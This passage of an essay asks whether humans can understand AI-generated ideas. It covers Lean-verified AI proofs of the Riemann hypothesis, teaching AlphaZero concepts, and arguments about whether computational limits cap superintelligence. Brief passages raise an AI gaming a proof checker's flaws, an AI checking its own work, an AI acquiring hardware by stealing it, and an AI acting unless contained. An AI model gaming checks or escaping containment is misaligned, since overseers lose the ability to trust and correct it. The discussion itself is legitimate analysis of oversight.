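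The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction, because it can't form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky expects that there are also concepts people can't form. In his view, the inborn structure that lets small children learn a language from limited conversation also makes some ideas easy to reach and, in doing so, puts others out of reach.

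In a passage that the forum discussion quotes, Deutsch replied to Rees that if human brains lack only speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If brains lack something that no machine could supply, he argued, then part of the world is inexplicable, which he called "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

The second half of this dilemma doesn't work against McGinn, who held that the link has an explanation that other minds could grasp. Something can have an explanation even if one species can't understand it. Rats can't grasp prime numbers, for example, but that doesn't make prime numbers inexplicable. Deutsch would reply that humans, unlike rats, are universal explainers, but this is the claim in dispute.

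He gave Patel a better argument, which is that anyone who claims something is impossible owes an explanation of why, as mathematicians have given for undecidable propositions. The bare suggestion that a problem may be beyond human brains could be made about any unsolved problem, including many that people later solved. This is a good reason not to give up on consciousness or any other particular problem. But it doesn't show that no closed concepts exist, and people are badly placed to look for them because, as one of the forum's commenters remarks, no human could think of something that humans can't think of.

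According to Deutsch, Rees also believes that extra hardware wouldn't help, because the extraterrestrials' brains would be adapted to concepts that ours can't hold. Deutsch replies, as he does about love and mathematical insight, that engineers could copy the special equipment and connect it to a human brain.

One commenter accepts that a gradually extended mind could come to understand anything, but adds that this future self could not travel back and explain it to the present one. Fourmilab's review of the book takes human reach to include the tools people build, "and perhaps our own intellectually transcendent descendents". With so broad a definition, the claim that humans can understand anything an AI understands can hardly be false, because almost any being that understood an AI would count as an extension of humanity. But this doesn't help people who have to approve an AI's plan next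 month, because they will have to judge it with the brains they have now.

### Patel's objection from differences between people

People differ widely in what they understand, which is odd if everyone can understand everything. Patel cited a national survey in which between 21 and 24 percent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driver's licence or add up a bank deposit slip. It seems doubtful that these people could have invented the theory of quantum computing.

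Deutsch said that some people have brain damage that would stop them, but that nearly a quarter of the population couldn't all have defective hardware. For most of them the obstacle had to be software, by which he meant the ideas and habits already in their minds, including what they wanted to learn. He gave the example of his fellow writer Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain capable of learning it, but will never want it enough to do the work. Several of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

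Patel asked why people would choose to do badly on tests and take worse-paid jobs. Deutsch replied that this reasoning was circular. He said that in a society where most good jobs required Mandarin, Hall would end up with simple work, and observers might wrongly blame his brain. Deutsch added that to take up quantum computing, someone who thinks mainly in terms of pride and fear would have to learn a whole culture of logic and argument, which is much more than a language.

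Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins who grew up in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as two scores by the same person on different days. Deutsch answered that something nobody has measured might explain this, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. If adults respond to some feature of a child's appearance without noticing, identical twins will get similar treatment wherever they live. Patel found it hard to believe that parents everywhere respond to a trait that researchers have never identified.

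Deutsch's explanation is possible, but nothing he told Patel makes it likely, and the simpler explanation is that genes affect how easily people learn. Deutsch can accept that, since he told Patel that software can be genetic too and that inborn software can still be changed. When Walker asked whether the heritability of behaviour limits universal explainers, Deutsch said that it would "if it was true", then argued that most of the debate leaves out creativity. For example, a short tennis player may think so hard about how to make up for his height that he becomes better than taller rivals. Pinker pointed out that heritability describes differences within a group of people and can't explain how a particular person came to have a particular idea. It also can't establish what that person could never learn.

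So the twin studies don't refute Deutsch's claim in principle, but his own replies show how little follows from it in practice. The US Foreign Service Institute allows about 2,200 hours of classes, or 55 weeks at forty hours a week, for an English speaker to reach a working level of Mandarin. If an AI came up with one equally demanding idea every month, a full-time student would need a little over a year to master the first, and by then the AI would have produced a dozen more. People who are able to learn may also refuse to start, as Hall does.

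### Facts that nothing shorter can account for

Two results from mathematics help to test the claim that anything can be understood. The first concerns Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. The first million digits of pi have low complexity, because a program of a few lines can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, so no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself.

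The proof is by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs with fewer than n − 20 digits, and each program prints at most one string. So for any n, fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 digits.

If explaining a string means deriving it from something shorter, then most strings have no explanation. Somebody can memorise a sequence of random coin tosses, but there is no reason behind it to grasp. This refutes the claim that anything can be understood if "anything" includes every detail of every fact, but it doesn't refute Deutsch's narrower claim that people can understand whatever is explicable. An AI has more room to store the coin tosses than a person has, but no better explanation of them.

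Explanations also leave things out. Deutsch told Pinker in Walker's dialogue that even an accurate list of the movements of atoms would not explain Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo. An explanation would mention strategy, guns and numbers of soldiers. Similarly, someone might explain how a language model does arithmetic without accounting for each of its 100 billion parameters. How much an overseer can safely leave out depends on the question. A general account of how a model handles requests could be correct and still omit the one odd phrase that makes it misbehave.

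No theorem shows that a trained model's parameters are random. Training gives them structure, and engineers routinely shrink models with little loss of performance. But nobody has shown that there is a short account of everything a large model does, and no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so people can't in general find out whether a shorter account exists.

A short description doesn't guarantee understanding either. The chess tables fill many terabytes, but a fairly short program can generate all of them from the rules of the game, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. Anyone who has read the program knows how it produces every move, but they still can't say why the 300th move of a 500-move win is better than the alternatives, except that the program calculated that it is.

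### Short theorems with enormous proofs

The logician Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem, announced in 1936, states that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs in a given formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference) but have short proofs in a stronger one. For example, in a consistent system T that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, logicians can write a sentence that amounts to "T has no proof of this sentence with fewer than 10^100 symbols."

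Suppose T had such a proof. The sentence would then be false, and checking the proof would give a proof of this in T. T would therefore prove both the sentence and its negation, which a consistent system can't do. So T has no such short proof, and the sentence is true.

T can nevertheless prove it. Only finitely many strings have fewer than 10^100 symbols, so a proof in T can consist of checking that each one is not a proof of the sentence. But the shortest proof in T has at least 10^100 symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

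No human or AI could ever write out that proof. But the reasoning in the last two paragraphs is short, and anyone who has followed it knows that the sentence is true and why. The reasoning is shorter than the proof because it assumes that T is consistent, and Gödel had already shown that T can't prove its own consistency. Adding this assumption to T gives a stronger system in which the sentence has a short proof, but the stronger system has its own short theorems with enormous proofs.

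This gives Deutsch some support, since people can avoid a hopelessly long proof by finding a new idea. But they may not always find one, and a shorter proof doesn't always explain more. Anyone can prove a difficult theorem in one line by adding the theorem itself as an axiom, but they will learn nothing from doing so.

In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to prove that it is possible to colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour, but impossible to do so for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². The proof filled 200 terabytes. Nobody has shown that a short proof is impossible, so the length of this one may have nothing to do with Gödel's theorem. People still don't know why the colouring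 fails at 7,825, and the computer produced no explanation either.

To understand something people can't, an AI would need ideas that people couldn't learn and that made a long calculation unnecessary. Being able to do the calculation wouldn't be enough. Kolmogorov's and Gödel's results neither show that such ideas exist nor rule them out. They do show that a description or proof can be too long to be useful to a human reader. A person reading one line a second would need 317 years to read a proof of ten billion lines, while a computer checking a million lines a second would finish in under three hours.

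Deutsch told Patel that if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists would simply write it as f(x). They couldn't work out its values, which would limit their predictions, but they could still understand its properties, much as people know the last digit of A(5,5). That might satisfy a physicist, but someone supervising an AI often needs a particular value, such as whether the plan it proposed will shut off a hospital's power.

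## What have AI-written proofs shown about human understanding?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Nobody had read it through. A day later the people who maintain Lean and its main library declared it correct. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in this kind of mathematics, then said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

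The zeta function takes a point on a plane as its input and encodes the prime numbers. According to the Riemann hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero lies on one particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If so, the primes never stray far from their expected frequency. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". The conclusions of these results are now all theorems, and mathematicians can use them without knowing how the proof works.

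Some of the strategy is known. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) summarises Alpöge's note, which traces the argument to a method that had already settled a similar question about curves over finite number systems. That method uses polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point, but this kind of vanishing has no obvious meaning for the whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea that solved this problem, a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The work took about six weeks, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of it.

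Volunteers who unpacked the code counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. Each theorem or lemma averages about twenty lines, so a specialist could probably follow almost any one of them. But reading them all at a line a minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would take about 140 years.

### How a small program certifies a proof nobody has read

A proof checker does the job of Turing's clerk. It has a short list of rules, and for each line of a proof it checks whether one of them permits that line. A much simplified example is a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. S(n) means the number after n, so 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), and so on. Addition has two rules: a + 0 can be replaced by a (rule 1), and a + S(b) can be replaced by S(a + b) (rule 2).

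| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) | definition of 2 |
| = S(2 + 1) | rule 2 |
| = S(2 + S(0)) | definition of 1 |
| = S(S(2 + 0)) | rule 2 |
| = S(S(2)) | rule 1 |
| = S(3) | definition of 3 |
| = 4 | definition of 4 |

To check a formal proof, a program only has to compare strings of symbols. It doesn't need to understand what numbers are or why people add them. Once it has accepted a line, it can use that line in later proofs, so it can check 819,000 lemmas one after another without ever considering the whole argument at once.

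The kernel, the part of Lean that does this checking, is tiny compared with the proofs it checks. It checks a step the same way whether Claude found it by insight or after a million failed guesses. Checking is also much easier than discovery, but at this scale it still takes substantial computing resources. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier Lean proof of 13 million lines, his own machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He describes this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena.

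The same post lists four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file of raw proof steps. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. The checkers ran only on the raw steps, so any malicious code hidden in the source could not affect them.

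### What people still have to trust

The kernel can only establish that one string of symbols follows from others. People have to decide whether the string means what they think it means, and this is easy to get wrong. Buzzard gives a line of Lean that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

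Accidentally making a statement too weak would be a worse mistake than making it too strong, because the weaker statement may well have a proof. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with a Lean proof" could easily have assumed so.

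For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was unusually small. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Alpöge's release also proves versions for a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions, using statements written for the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* checks those statements clause by clause and finds that two of them would have been false with "at least 0" in place of "more than 0".

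So people had to carefully read about twenty lines, along with the definitions those lines use, instead of 17 million. That is far less reading, but formal statements aren't always so short. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, currently takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom recently produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions.

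Alpöge's theorems depend on Lean's three standard axioms. The best known is the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use without comment. Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, but volunteers searched the code and found no uses of it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a 1997 result that translates ordinary set theory into a logical system of Lean's kind and back, with some extra assumptions about very large sets. Roughly, anyone who trusts those assumptions can trust Lean's rules.

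Anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof still has to trust the checker. Lean's developers had to repair a flaw in the kernel in the summer of 2026, and an AI rewarded for passing the check might find such a flaw before they do. Several checkers were therefore used, because a proof that exploited a mistake in one would probably fail in another. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem. Those proofs assume set theory, and Gödel showed why they have to assume something. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) adds that Claude wrote con-leche. If that had been the only checker, Claude would in effect have been checking its own work, but Lean's own kernel and third-party checkers also accepted the proof.

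Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who documented the checks, put the chance that anything was wrong at "approximately zero".

### The page counts

Press reports gave very different lengths for the proof. Alpöge wrote in his note that he and Claude had drafted an ordinary prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he had decided not to share. Three days later he said the figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's admission that he had been "yoloing a lot in there" and that most of it was probably unnecessary. Neither number affects whether the proof is right, because the checkers examined only the code.

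A third figure, just under 1,000 pages, refers to a different proof, which Alessandro Masullo had worked on for more than a decade without AI. Anthropic's announcement pushed him to release it early. Some reports therefore contrasted a readable human proof with an unreadable machine one, but Masullo's proof turned out to be circular. McBurnett recounts that about ninety people and their coding agents translated its 940 pages into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which it was meant to prove.

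So the document nobody had read was correct, although the readable one was wrong. Mathematicians had always known that a clear argument can be mistaken, but they had rarely encountered a correct one this obscure.

### Length, style or concepts?

People might be unable to follow a proof because of its length, the way it is written, or its use of ideas that human minds can't form. Only the last would support Colin McGinn's suspicion that some truths are beyond human understanding.

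Length explains a good deal, but much of that length was padding. Within ten days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the 17 million lines as about 300,000, with a reading guide. Reading those at a line a minute would take two and a half working years, which is within the range of what people already do for a PhD. Formal proofs are also bulky in general. The 13 million lines that Buzzard tried to compile were a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which number theorists have understood since the 1990s, so people can understand a theorem well even when its Lean file is huge.

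Poor writing can also make a proof hard to understand. In August, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which means roughly that complex numbers can serve as its coordinates. The paper, written with Claude, was nearly 100 pages long. Many human papers in geometry are as long, but Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that this one was "so poorly written" as to be a serious obstacle.

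Two other results were better received. One was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and says that the zeros of the zeta function stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. An AI proved it in the autumn, and human experts had worked through the argument by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

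The other was the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary space moves most lines but leaves one, its axis, where it was. The problem asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space likewise keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. On 2 December Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, constructing one that doesn't. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 article by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed the proof checkers.

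That paper is five pages long and settles a question that specialists had failed to answer for decades, yet specialists could follow it. A superhuman discovery therefore doesn't have to be incomprehensible, although the form of this one probably made it easier to understand. A counterexample is a single object, and the reader only has to see that it has the claimed properties, whereas the Riemann hypothesis is about infinitely many zeros.

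The ingredients that Alpöge lists, such as Iwasawa theory and relative trace formulas, all come from human number theory, and the difficulty seems to be how many there are and how they fit together. Alpöge thinks that mathematicians lack the right definitions, and he blames whatever is still hard on a setup that is "just dumb at the moment", as McBurnett reports. If he is right, people or AIs will invent the missing concepts and then teach them, as happened with negative numbers. It is too early to be sure, but nothing in these cases so far resembles a rat's inability to grasp primes, and much of the difficulty looks like the result of bad writing.

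But AIs are doing much of the explaining. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page exposition of the Riemann proof, which Claude and two other AI systems wrote at his direction, followed by a 45-page outline of the shortened version. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had Claude draft a 73-page account that lists the steps it still takes on trust. Lean checks the code but not the English, so an exposition could be fluent and subtly wrong about why the theorem holds, even though the theorem is true. To catch such errors, readers have to compare the explanation with the code themselves or get another AI to do it.

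### Does an unread proof count?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. People usually believe things because somebody told them, but a proof, in their view, gives readers reasons that don't depend on anyone's word, because they can in principle check it themselves. Proofs also pass on, between mathematicians, the ideas that sustain the subject. They argue that a file only machines can process doesn't give readers such reasons or pass on ideas.

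The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complains that no human can claim to understand the announced proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct.

People on the other side want above all to know what is true. Thomas Hales has better reasons for this than most. In 1998 he proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, with a long, computer-assisted argument. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 percent certain of it, and he and his collaborators then spent about 20 work-years turning it into a formal proof. Hales cares about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero,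 2026) gives the popular version of this view, that people now know the hypothesis is true even if they don't know how or why.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "proof", which has always meant both a guarantee that a result is true and an explanation of why, because until recently the two nearly always came together. Alpöge's code is a better guarantee than almost any proof in the journals. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say published proofs are full of gaps and often contain small mistakes.

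Their point about checking a proof by oneself concerns what is possible in principle. In principle a mathematician can also check the Lean file by hand, though it would take her 140 years. In practice she can't, but she also cites the classification of finite simple groups without having checked its original proof, which fills thousands of journal pages. She relies on colleagues for that theorem and on the output of several independent programs for the Lean proof. Relying on the programs seems safer, and anyone with a big enough computer can run them again without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic.

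The critics have a stronger case about explanation. A number theorist who learns only that the hypothesis is true had probably assumed it already, and she gains no technique for the next problem.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, written in August, Terence Tao of UCLA (2026) warned that a major result might get a verified proof that no human understood well enough to explain. Such a proof appeared three months later. Tao divides the solving of a problem into five stages: someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians absorb it into their own work, and the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has greatly sped up the first two stages. The later ones need the attention of experts, who were already short of time, so he expects a backlog of proofs, which he calls "proof indigestion". He proposes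 giving less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining, refereeing and reorganising AI-generated proofs.

Tao doesn't think that better AI writing would solve the problem by itself, since a proof can also be too smooth. When a human author struggles with a step, it tends to show in an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. Tao reproduces a page by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, covered in the frustrated notes Tao wrote on it when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such pages. An AI that made every step look equally easy would have spared him that struggle, but he might have learned less.

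Tao's argument is about mathematics, where waiting does no harm. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication and at least two years of public scrutiny before it pays.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Researchers can also look inside an AI for an idea and teach it to people directly, rather than wait for people to make sense of the AI's output. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human.

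AlphaZero represents a position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from slightly worse ones it rejected, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. To test whether a candidate could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the candidate only if the weaker version then got better at choosing the stronger version's moves in new positions. They also discarded candidates they could reconstruct just as well from human games, since people presumably knew those already.

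They then gave puzzles based on the surviving concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters. Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's moves for them, and finally tried new puzzles built on the same concepts. Nobody told them in words what the concepts were. All four did better on the last set than on the first.

This is encouraging, but only four people took part, and each solved only a few dozen puzzles. On a test of twelve puzzles, one lucky guess adds eight percentage points to the score. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement may have come from warming up or from realising that the obvious move was usually wrong. The score also measured only whether a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, though a strong player who finds a good move can often explain why it is good.

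Together, the study and the proofs give Deutsch's side of the argument some support. People who have made a serious effort to understand a machine's ideas have generally made progress, and nobody has yet found a concept that is demonstrably beyond human understanding. But the study's pupils were four of the best players alive, and the ideas were small enough to fit into a handful of puzzles. Explaining the Riemann proof took many people and a great deal of help from the same kind of AI that wrote it, and the resulting account still relies on trust for some steps.

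In both cases, too, people could tell that the machine was right long before they understood why. AlphaZero won its games, and Lean's kernel accepted the proof. An engineer who asks an AI to redesign a hospital's power supply has no twenty-line statement of what "safe" means to check the plan against, and if she tests the plan by using it, a flaw could harm patients before she discovers it.

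## Do the limits of computation keep a superintelligence weak?

Some problems are too hard for any computer, including any AI, and several sceptics have argued that this will stop AIs from becoming much more powerful than people. Unlike the ceiling argument, their arguments take time and memory into account from the start. But the sceptics often consider the time and memory needed for something that a dangerous AI wouldn't have to do, such as finding a perfect answer or thinking exactly as a human does.

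### Naam's calculation

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, made a well-known version of the argument in two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross in early 2014. Naam pointed out that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, yet still find it hard to model molecules. Even with the fastest and crudest methods, the time needed grows with the square of the size of the problem. If designing minds is similar, each improvement will take more computation than the last, and an AI that improves itself will soon slow down.

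In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes Naam's central calculation. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, Naam wrote, then an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

The 70 percent seems to come from a square root. An AI with an intelligence of 2 does two units of work, enough to build a successor with an intelligence of √2, or about 1.4, which is 70 percent of 2. But by the same rule, a team with an intelligence of 1 could only have built an AI with an intelligence of 1, and Naam assumed that it had built one twice as intelligent. Gwern adds that the AI could always copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor with almost no work.

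A consistent version is easy to work out. Suppose the team takes a year to build an AI with an intelligence of 2, which is four units of work. The AI works twice as fast as the team, so it does eight units in the following year. If it starts from scratch, eight units pay for an intelligence of √8, or 2.8. If it can add its work to the team's, the total is twelve units, which pay for 3.5. Carrying on in the same way gives these figures:

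| | Each designer starts from scratch | Each designer builds on earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Third AI | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Fourth AI | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| Fifth AI | 3.8 | 8.6 |

The AIs that start from scratch approach 4 but never reach it. The ones that build on earlier work keep improving without limit, eventually by almost two units a year. Naam was right that a problem of this kind doesn't produce an explosion. But even the AIs that start from scratch end up almost four times as intelligent as the whole team that built the first one. With twice the computing power, their limit would be 8.

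Naam's second post included a reader's graphs, in which improvement levelled off in almost every case where difficulty grew faster than linearly. A computer scientist trained in complexity theory suggested on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) that designing machines may be like chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. In one such model, by contrast with most of the reader's graphs, intelligence never levels off. After time T it grows like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. The writer William Hertling, replying to Naam in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, because the answer depends on a string of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

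A gradual or temporary speed-up could still be dangerous. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* accepts that the gains might soon stop, but warns that self-improving AI would probably speed up the development of more capable systems more than it sped up safety research.

### Gwern's reply

Gwern reconstructs the general argument behind calculations like Naam's. According to this argument, most tasks that matter are computationally hard, and nobody can solve a hard problem unless it is small. So the best AI will solve only slightly larger problems than people can, which will bring it only slightly greater rewards, and these will make little difference in the long run. The conclusion depends on all of these premises, and Gwern thinks each is doubtful or false.

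The claim that most tasks are hard relies on worst cases and exact answers, but engineers usually need neither. By 2007, for example, mathematicians working on the travelling salesman problem had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. Planning programs solve some airport scheduling problems by turning them into logical formulas with more than a million variables and 100 million clauses. People can also change the task, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor when a robot is bad at finding its way around.

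More computing power would let the best AI solve larger problems, but how much larger depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Extra power hardly helps when that growth is exponential, but if a program takes n² steps, a million times more power lets it handle problems a thousand times as large. Complexity theorists also deliberately ignore constant factors, such as the speed of the chips and the quality of the code, so two programs in the same complexity class can differ in speed by a factor of thousands. Naam's model holds the hardware fixed, but a capable AI could earn, borrow or steal more of it.

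A slight advantage at a task may bring an AI a large reward. Gwern's example is Magnus Carlsen, whose chess rating peaked at about 2882, and Komodo, a program rated 3358 in 2016. The rating formula predicts that Komodo would score 94 percent against Carlsen. If every game ended in a win or a loss, Komodo would then win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

Small advantages also build up. Suppose two players have 100 chips each and bet one chip at a time until one of them has all 200. If one player wins 51 percent of the bets, that player has a 98 percent chance of winning all the chips. Someone who watched only ten bets would probably not notice that either player had an advantage.

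Gwern also finds diminishing returns in animal brains. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't 11 times as good at catching mice. People have about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and although each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, people control the planet.

These replies refute the claim that an AI must be weak because its problems are hard, but they don't show how strong any particular AI will be. Gwern says working that out would take a much more detailed analysis, one that connects computing power to performance on real tasks, and that performance to economic or military results.

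A complexity theorist who debated the essay with Gwern online accepted the usual objections about constant factors and worst cases, but argued that some problems are hard in practice too. For example, even a computer the size of a galaxy might never calculate who would win with perfect play, and by how much, from a random arrangement of stones on a Go board. An AI would therefore not be omnipotent, but it could still win at Go, because it would only have to play better than an opponent who couldn't calculate the answer either.

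### Fourteen more steps into the future

The theorist's other examples were chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. The error-growth time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). If a forecaster's first measurement is off by ε and she can tolerate an error of Δ, her forecast is useful for ln(Δ/ε) error-growth times.

If her initial error is a thousandth of what she can tolerate, her forecast lasts for about 7 error-growth times, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. If an AI measures the same system a million times more precisely, its initial error is a billionth of what is tolerable. The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, so its forecast lasts for about 21 error-growth times, only 14 more than hers.

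How much further ahead the AI can predict depends on the system. For the inner planets, one error-growth time is about 5 million years, so the AI gains 70 million years. If errors in a weather forecast grow by the same factor every two days, it gains four weeks. Four weeks may be optimistic, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit weather forecasts to a few weeks, however good the instruments. A broom balanced upright on a palm has an error-growth time of about a third of a second, so the AI gains less than five seconds.

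The physicist Stephen Wolfram described a related limit in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its result with much less work than running every step. His favourite example, Rule 30, starts with one black cell in a row of white cells. In the next row, each cell takes the colour its left-hand neighbour had, or the opposite colour if the cell itself or its right-hand neighbour was black. The column below the first black cell looks as random as a series of coin tosses. Wolfram suspects that there is no shortcut to finding the column's millionth cell, and in 2019 he offered a prize for a proof.

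An AI with fast computers could run Rule 30 for a million steps almost instantly, so irreducibility doesn't keep it from getting the result early. Irreducibility is a more serious limit when the process is a large part of the physical world, because no computer inside the world can simulate everything around it in full detail faster than it happens.

Chaos and irreducibility therefore rule out plans that depend on knowing exactly how a storm will develop next year or, if politics is similar, exactly how a crowd will react to a speech. Many other plans remain possible. A casino makes money without predicting any single spin of the roulette wheel, because it knows the average result. Although nobody can predict which way a broom will fall, a child can keep it upright for minutes by watching it and moving a hand. Gwern quotes a saying based on the mathematician John von Neumann's ideas, that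 people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Controlling an unstable process takes frequent measurements and quick corrections, and a fast machine would be good at both.

The same disagreement appears in *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post whose author thinks that complexity theory is of no practical use for judging the limits of AI. One commenter objected that the world is chaotic, since nobody can know who will notice a plan or how they will react. Another doubted that a superintelligence could develop radically new technology on the first attempt. The author replied that it might need some trials, but far fewer than people would, and that it could carry them out unless somebody had already contained it.

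The need to experiment, which the commenters point out, does give people some protection, because an AI's experiments may fail in ways that people notice and can respond to. How much this helps depends on whether anyone is watching and how quickly they can act.

### Human thought on other hardware

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) accepts that any computer with unlimited time and memory could imitate human thought. But he points out that no computer has either, and that "real time makes a huge difference". He concludes that thought very like a human's will only run well on something very like human brain tissue. He adds that growing such tissue would be expensive, and that people can already make a human being in nine months.

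Kelly's point about time is a good objection to the ceiling argument, and it makes it plausible that a faithful silicon copy of a human mind would be slow and expensive to run. But the AIs people worry about are not such copies. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, argues that a dangerous AI only has to be good at predicting and changing the world, and can do this in its own way. It also lists handicaps of being made of living cells. For example, neurons in the human cortex are already close to the size below which they would start to fire at random.

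Kelly expects silicon AIs to think in alien ways and calls this their main strength. He compares them to aircraft, whose designers gave up flapping wings for fixed wings and propellers. An airliner can't land on a branch, but it flies about ten times as fast as a pigeon. Similarly, an AI might be a poor imitation of a human and still defeat people at something that matters to them.

### Learning from human behaviour

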